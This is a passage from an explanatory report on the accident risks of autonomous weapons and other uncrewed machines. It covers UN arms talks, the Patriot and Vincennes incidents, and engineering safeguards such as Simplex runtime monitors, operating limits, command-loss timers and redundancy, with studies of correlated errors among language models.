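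Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, describes Russia as dragging out the talks and lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

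Support is wider outside that forum. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Governments have not yet agreed on how to apply the term "unpredictable", which is the part of the proposal most relevant to hidden interactions.

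### Whether such accidents are avoidable

Scholars disagree about whether good design and management could prevent these accidents. Two friendly-fire incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq are central to the debate. Both involved the Patriot, the system that had failed to stop a missile in 1991 because of a timing fault.

In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing its crew of two. The software had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator accepted the software's identification. Commanders then put the batteries on standby. On 2 April a false missile track appeared on one battery's screen, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile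 that hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft.

Scharre treats both wrong kills by Patriot batteries as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, meaning that they resulted from complexity and tight coupling. The war involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 allied sorties, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two wrong kills would be a rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about three million encounters without a failure to exclude that rate.

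Perrow's theory also includes a dilemma about authority, summarised in Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*. Tightly coupled systems need central control because a small mishap can spread before anybody has time to discuss it, but complex systems need decisions to be made by the people on the spot, who understand the details. An organisation cannot fully meet both needs, so some accidents will happen.

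High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They have studied organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents, such as the crews of US nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. The theorists attribute this record to a culture that defers to experience, learns from small failures, and moves authority up or down as the situation demands. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared their theory with Perrow's, using accidents and near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, even though no accident had led to a nuclear detonation.

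Ding thinks both theories begin too late, after the armed forces have received the equipment. Many of the decisions that affect safety come years earlier, and one study of military aviation mishaps put 70 to 90 per cent of these decisions in the concept stage. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, build the system and test it, and the people who will use it comment only near the end. By then changes are expensive, so confusing controls and known faults remain. Developers also never hear about conditions that any user could have described.

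The two incidents involved the same equipment in the same war but support different theories. The loss of the Tornado supports Ding's theory, because operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a radar-seeking missile, and training exercises had shown that the recognition equipment performed poorly. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better, because false tracks caused by neighbouring radars would have been hard to discover during development, as Ding accepts.

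The case of the cruiser USS Vincennes is harder to classify. In 1988 its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. One reconstruction suggests that the ship's computer had given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft coming in to land, so a crew member who looked up the old number saw a descending plane. If that is right, a hidden interaction contributed to the disaster. Ding replies that developers should have foreseen the confusion and added a warning. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had also argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

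High reliability theory fits the case of the destroyer USS John S. McCain least well. The ship collided with a tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its captain did not fully understand the automated steering and was used to running it in a backup mode, which removed some safeguards. The theory counts such freedom to work around procedures as a strength, but here it made an accident more likely.

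Ding's one example of success is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team called Kessel Run ran the program that scheduled more than 2,600 flights. When the program began to fail under the load, the team asked its users what they needed and repaired it within 12 hours. Ding cautions that this was a single mission and that frequent changes may not suit something like nuclear command. All four of his cases are American, and he chose the accidents because other scholars often use the rival theories to explain them.

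None of these theories was written for a weapon that nobody can reach, but such a weapon presents an extreme form of Perrow's dilemma about authority. The central command cannot intervene, and the program that may be at fault makes all the decisions on the spot. Even a slow-moving vehicle is then, in effect, tightly coupled, because no person can step in between a fault and its consequences. But the claim that accidents are inevitable given enough time is of little use to a commander, because it is true of any system with a failure rate above zero. The theory does not distinguish a weapon that fails once a year from one that fails once in a million years.

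Submarine crews keep an excellent record during long periods out of contact because they have experts on board. This record seems to support high reliability theory, but an uncrewed submarine's experts stay on shore, where they can act only before it sails and after it returns.

Ding's remedy works best for systems out of contact, because most of it happens before launch. A sailor who knows how commanders will use the vehicle can tell its designers to expect a 90-day mission when they had planned for five days. However, better controls matter less when nobody is operating them, and a 12-hour repair is impossible if the vehicle is not receiving messages. Users can also report only what they have seen, so they can describe the conditions a learned targeting system will meet, but not which combinations of those conditions will make it fail.

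### The case for these weapons and the case for banning them

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they should be compared with what a commander would otherwise do. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, CSIS reports, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. People also kill the wrong targets, sometimes deliberately. Scharre accepts that commanders could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully in narrow settings, such as against military vessels under water, where there are no civilians.

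CSIS adds that deliberating puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia is meanwhile learning from every engagement in Ukraine. This argument is stronger for drones that send back data than for those that don't. A munition that loses its link and then destroys itself also destroys the record of its mistakes, so a country could use thousands of them and learn little about why some hit the wrong target.

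Some arguments for a ban do not depend on accidents. Many supporters object to a machine deciding whom to kill, and they fear that nobody would be answerable for an unlawful death. UNIDIR considers that concern important but incomplete, because a weapon can do terrible harm that no one intended, even when it is clear who is responsible. If testing cannot show that such failures are rare enough, and no one can stop the weapon once it starts to fail, careful management offers less protection than it does for a power station.

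That reasoning is strongest for a weapon that carries many shots, searches a wide area for days, and uses a learned component to choose its targets. It is much weaker for a missile that flies for four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person selected, so it does not by itself justify banning both.

A rule against "unpredictable" weapons would have to distinguish them from predictable ones, and the word may be too vague for that. Scharre points out that a complex system can be predictable in most conditions but hard to verify in all of them. If any unverified condition makes a weapon unpredictable, the rule would cover every learned targeting system and much conventional software. The rule would permit a drone that fails only when a particular rival is nearby if a good record in tests is enough to make a weapon predictable.

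## Design measures that limit the damage

Engineers can limit the damage from a failure even when they cannot tell which combination of conditions will cause it. Most such measures are ordinary rules, physical limits or spare parts, so engineers can check them with the methods they use for conventional equipment.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Runtime assurance places a check between a controller that nobody can fully verify and the machine it steers. The best-known design, Simplex, dates from before the current wave of machine learning. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a runtime monitor. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

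1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as speeding up.
2. The monitor reads the machine's position and speed from sensors.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety after that action.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes control.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback does not have to do the learned controller's job. In a car, for example, the fallback may only be able to brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. Engineers can therefore retrain the network and keep their evidence for the monitor, although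 they would have to restart a count of successful trials.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes slow it at a rate a, and τ is the delay between the monitor's reading and the moment the brakes take hold. To stop, the vehicle needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

With a delay of half a second, and braking at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road and half that on a wet one, the distances are:

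| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 | 15 m | 25 m |
| 15 | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 20 | 50 m | 90 m |

The switching rule is to brake as soon as the distance to the wall falls to the stopping distance. A full version would also allow for any speed the vehicle could gain during the delay. If the sensors detect walls from 30 metres away, the vehicle also needs a speed limit of 15 metres per second on a dry road, because it could not stop in time at a higher speed. Both rules work the same way however many factors made the learned controller drive at the wall.

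These monitors depend on knowing which states are safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The last safe position is further back, and designers can misjudge where it is. If they used the dry-road figures and the road was wet, the vehicle would brake 30 metres from the wall and still hit it at about 10.6 metres per second. That would be a hidden interaction between speed and rain in the monitor itself. Using the wet-road figures all the time would avoid it, but would cut the speed limit to about 11 metres per second.

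The best evidence for the method comes from a system that monitors human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an F-16's path and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

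This record shows that a simple fallback can rescue a controller that has failed completely. But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because it stays still and the aircraft carries a map of it. Even so, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a part it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Adding the monitor created new interactions that its designers had to find in advance.

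On an unattended machine, nobody can overrule a false alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback then keeps control permanently. A single false alarm could therefore end a mission. Returning control to the main controller immediately avoids this, but the machine may then switch back and forth between controllers near the boundary where the fallback takes over, which can wear out its moving parts.

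The method also fails for harms that the monitor cannot measure. The monitor can compare two distances, but there is no similar formula for deciding whether an object is a friendly radar. If the monitor gets the wall's position from the same learned vision system as the main controller, a single error in that system makes both fail.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight the way a car can brake to a standstill, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circles for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft instead. Circling is safe only while the aircraft has fuel, but it gives a person or another program time to act.

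A submersible that floats up under an ice shelf can be trapped, so its only real fallback is to travel home, and the monitor has to ensure that enough power remains for the trip. Suppose a vehicle moves through the water at 1.5 metres per second, has power for 30 hours, and has a current of 0.5 metres per second behind it on the way in. It travels in at 2 metres per second and back at 1, so it must turn round after 10 hours, 72 kilometres in. If its program turned it round at half power, it would be 108 kilometres in and its battery would run out halfway home. The latest safe turning point depends on the current, which may change after the vehicle has passed.

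A fallback like this journey is harder to verify than a brake. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can remove the need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the arrangement provably prevented collisions. Such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they no longer hold if the real aircraft behaves very differently.

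### Limits on actions, time, area and energy

An operating limit caps the loss even if no one has calculated which states are safe. The earlier formula for a weapon's damage applies to any machine if we replace the number of shots on board with the number of actions the machine is allowed to take.

Suppose a purchasing agent can spend up to $50 on an order and place 20 orders a day, and nobody checks on it for 30 days. It can waste at most $30,000. Limiting it to 100 orders in total reduces that to $5,000. If the chance of a fault is 19 per cent, the expected loss is at most $950, but the $5,000 cap holds even if a fault is certain. Testing can't guarantee a maximum loss in this way. The cap applies to each agent, though, so twenty agents with the same flaw could waste $100,000.

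Limiting the area a machine can reach limits what it can damage. A submersible confined to a stretch of seabed with three cables can damage at most three cables. Energy limits are the hardest for a software fault to defeat, because the amount of energy a battery holds doesn't depend on the program. A vehicle that draws at least 500 watts while moving can travel for at most 20 hours on 10 kilowatt-hours.

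A limit on the number of actions a system can take is often weak because it does not limit the harm a single action can do. A limit of one action a day gives little protection if that action can delete a company's records. The count can also be wrong if it is kept in memory that a restart clears, since each restart then gives the system a new allowance. A limit can also block needed actions, as when the trading agent AllPath used up five of its one-use rules on trades that never took place.

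Limits also stop good actions along with bad ones. This tradeoff is easiest to justify for fast systems. An automatic halt at a loss of $20 million would have stopped Knight Capital's program after about two minutes instead of 45. Hobbs and colleagues mention a similar safeguard for whole markets. US rules require exchanges to halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls by any of three set amounts.

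### Timers for lost contact

Many spacecraft carry a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, the software treats the silence as a sign that the receiver has failed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Command-loss timer*, the craft then enters safe mode, tries to restore contact (sometimes by switching to spare radio equipment), or does both. In safe mode, a craft typically shuts down whatever it doesn't need and waits in a simple, predictable state for engineers to find the problem.

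Other faults can also trigger safe mode. NASA's Juno probe entered it twice on 4 April 2025, during its 71st close approach to Jupiter, and returned to normal within a week (SatNews, *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode*, 2025). Safe mode gave the engineers time they would not otherwise have had.

A timer limits the correction delay. A machine that commits one harmful act every six hours could commit about 120 in a month without contact, but a three-day timer would stop it after about 12. However, the timer detects only silence, so it never runs out if commands keep arriving, however badly the machine behaves. It must also be longer than any planned silence. The research submersible Ran worked for over 24 hours at a time without communication, so a 12-hour timer would have interrupted normal dives.

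Stopping can be the wrong response. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes a safe, commandable state as the main aim of automatic fault protection, except during critical events. An otherwise working probe could fly past a planet if its fault protection stopped the engine halfway through the burn meant to put it into orbit.

### Freezing what the machine has learned

A developer can switch off learning before a mission, so that the parameters stay as they were in the tests and each vehicle still matches the copy on shore. However, the network then cannot adapt when its surroundings change.

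In the earlier example of drift, a frozen vehicle has a 52 per cent chance of meeting the dangerous combination in 90 days. If learning cancelled the drift completely, that would fall to 19 per cent. But suppose each update also has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a serious new fault. With daily updates, the total risk is

1 − 0.806 × 0.995⁹⁰ ≈ 0.49,

which is hardly better than freezing. With twelve weekly updates that still kept up with the drift, it would be about 24 per cent. So a few updates may be worth the risk where constant learning is not, but operators seldom know how likely an update is to do harm.

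Phan and colleagues let a neural network keep learning during use while a monitor checks its actions. When the network proposes an unsafe action, a fallback controller takes over and the system retrains the network, which can later regain control. They tested this on a rover driving among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. The monitor protects against updates that would cause a collision, but not against changes in behaviour that it doesn't measure.

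An agent built on a language model can still change after the model's parameters are frozen. AllPath's trading rules, for example, were outside the model and kept changing. To keep an agent as it was tested, an operator must also freeze its stored notes, rules and tools, or at least record every change to them.

### Lengthening unsupervised runs in stages

Operators can also begin with short runs and extend them only after each one succeeds. If the first run lasts 8 hours and each later run is twice as long as the one before, the first eight runs total 2,040 hours and the ninth lasts 2,048 hours, or about 85 days. If the first eight succeed, an observer with no other reason to trust the machine should give it roughly an even chance of completing the ninth, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

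This method is good at finding faults that depend on running time. The third run lasts 32 hours, which is long enough to reveal the Patriot's timing fault if somebody tests the tracking at the end. The method is much worse at finding faults that depend on rare combinations. A fault that arises once in 10,000 hours has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the eight runs. The method can also miss seasonal changes if every early run takes place in summer.

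The argument for staging is based more on this arithmetic than on experiments. A runtime monitor makes the early stages safer, which was the original purpose of Simplex. After retraining, the operator should start again with short runs, and avoiding this restart can be a strong practical reason to freeze the parameters.

### Recorders that survive a loss

A recorder cannot protect the machine that carries it, but its data can help prevent the loss of the next one. It needs its own power and a way to be recovered, such as a capsule that floats to the surface, although a capsule released under an ice shelf would be trapped there too. A vehicle that passes within range of a ship can instead send a summary on each pass.

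The inputs and random choices that engineers need for a replay take up a lot of space. Ten images a second, at one megabyte each, come to about 78 terabytes in 90 days. Keeping only the last hour takes 36 gigabytes, but may lose the record of a cause that arose much earlier, as causes often did in the failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. A better compromise is to keep the last hour in full, along with brief samples from the whole mission and a record of every change to the machine's memory.

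The recorder should also log every time a safeguard acts, as is required for Auto GCAS. If a monitor stops 99 out of 100 dangerous actions, engineers will have about 99 harmless warnings for every accident. Without the log, they would miss those warnings and think the learned controller was far safer than it was.

### Spare parts and separately written programs

Redundancy means adding a part that can take over another's job. Suppose three computers each give a wrong answer with probability p = 0.01, and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

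3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.0003.

If a tenth of each computer's errors come from a cause that all three share, the failure rate rises fourfold, to about 0.0012, and most of the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

In the paper associated with Borrie, UNIDIR warns that operators who trust a backup may take more risks, and that backup parts add interactions. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but with three copies of each, the 30 parts form 435. This count overstates the danger because engineers can keep most of the copies apart. The added interactions are a stronger concern for parts that connect the copies, such as a shared power supply or the program that counts their votes.

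Identical copies of a program share all its faults, so redundancy in software requires different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more.

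The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two tests.

The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that no flaw in the specification had caused these mistakes. They stressed that they had studied only one small program, and that their result did not show the method to be useless, only less reliable than it would be if the versions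 failed independently.

Disagreement between different programs can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs disagreed. This works well when the system has a safe state to switch to, but it misses any error that both programs make.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting bad programs, as the worst one accounted for more than half of all individual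 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Combining models from several companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

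Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

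n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three, ρ was 0.56, so their votes gave as much evidence as about 1.4 independent votes. Ten smaller judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, gave as much as about 3.5 independent votes. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three strong judges was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5 per cent.

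A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Using models from different families also does not guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was checking.

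In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24 per cent when the same model wrote all five. The result most relevant to hidden interactions is that the programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup is most needed.

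All these studies used text or code, so their figures may not apply to networks that steer vehicles. Still, the results suggest that a second learned model is a poor substitute for a different kind of fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends using different algorithms or sensors, because identical copies would share any design faults.

### What designers must know in advance

None of these measures requires a list of the interactions that could occur. They differ in what designers have to know instead:

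| Measure | Does it work if nobody foresaw the interaction? | What designers must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Yes, if the harm is one the monitor measures | Which states are safe and how the machine moves |
| Operating limits | Yes | The most harm one action can do |
| Command-loss timer | Yes, but only after contact is lost | A safe state and the longest planned silence |
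| Frozen parameters | Only against interactions that new learning would create | That conditions will stay close to those in the tests |
| Staged runs | Only if it appears in an early run | That early runs resemble later ones |
| Recorder | Yes, but only for the next machine | Which data a replay needs |
| Redundancy | Only if the versions fail on different inputs | How their failures are related |

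Operating limits require the least knowledge, so they are the natural first choice for a machine that will be out of reach. Runtime assurance lets the machine do more useful work, but it only protects against hazards that engineers understand well. Redundancy is the least dependable of the seven measures against unforeseen interactions, because its benefit depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently, which is the hardest thing to find out.

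The measures can also interfere with one another. When contact is lost, a timer may turn on a second transmitter while a low-battery rule turns equipment off. McDonald and Lightsey's *Fault Management in Small Satellites* therefore recommends explicit rules for how fault responses interact. Because people write these responses as ordinary rules, engineers can test their combinations far more thoroughly than they can test the interactions inside a neural network. Seven responses, each active or inactive, have only 128 combinations. The order in which they start may also matter, as it did on Deep Space 1. But seven responses can start in only 5,040 orders, and a computer can simulate them all.
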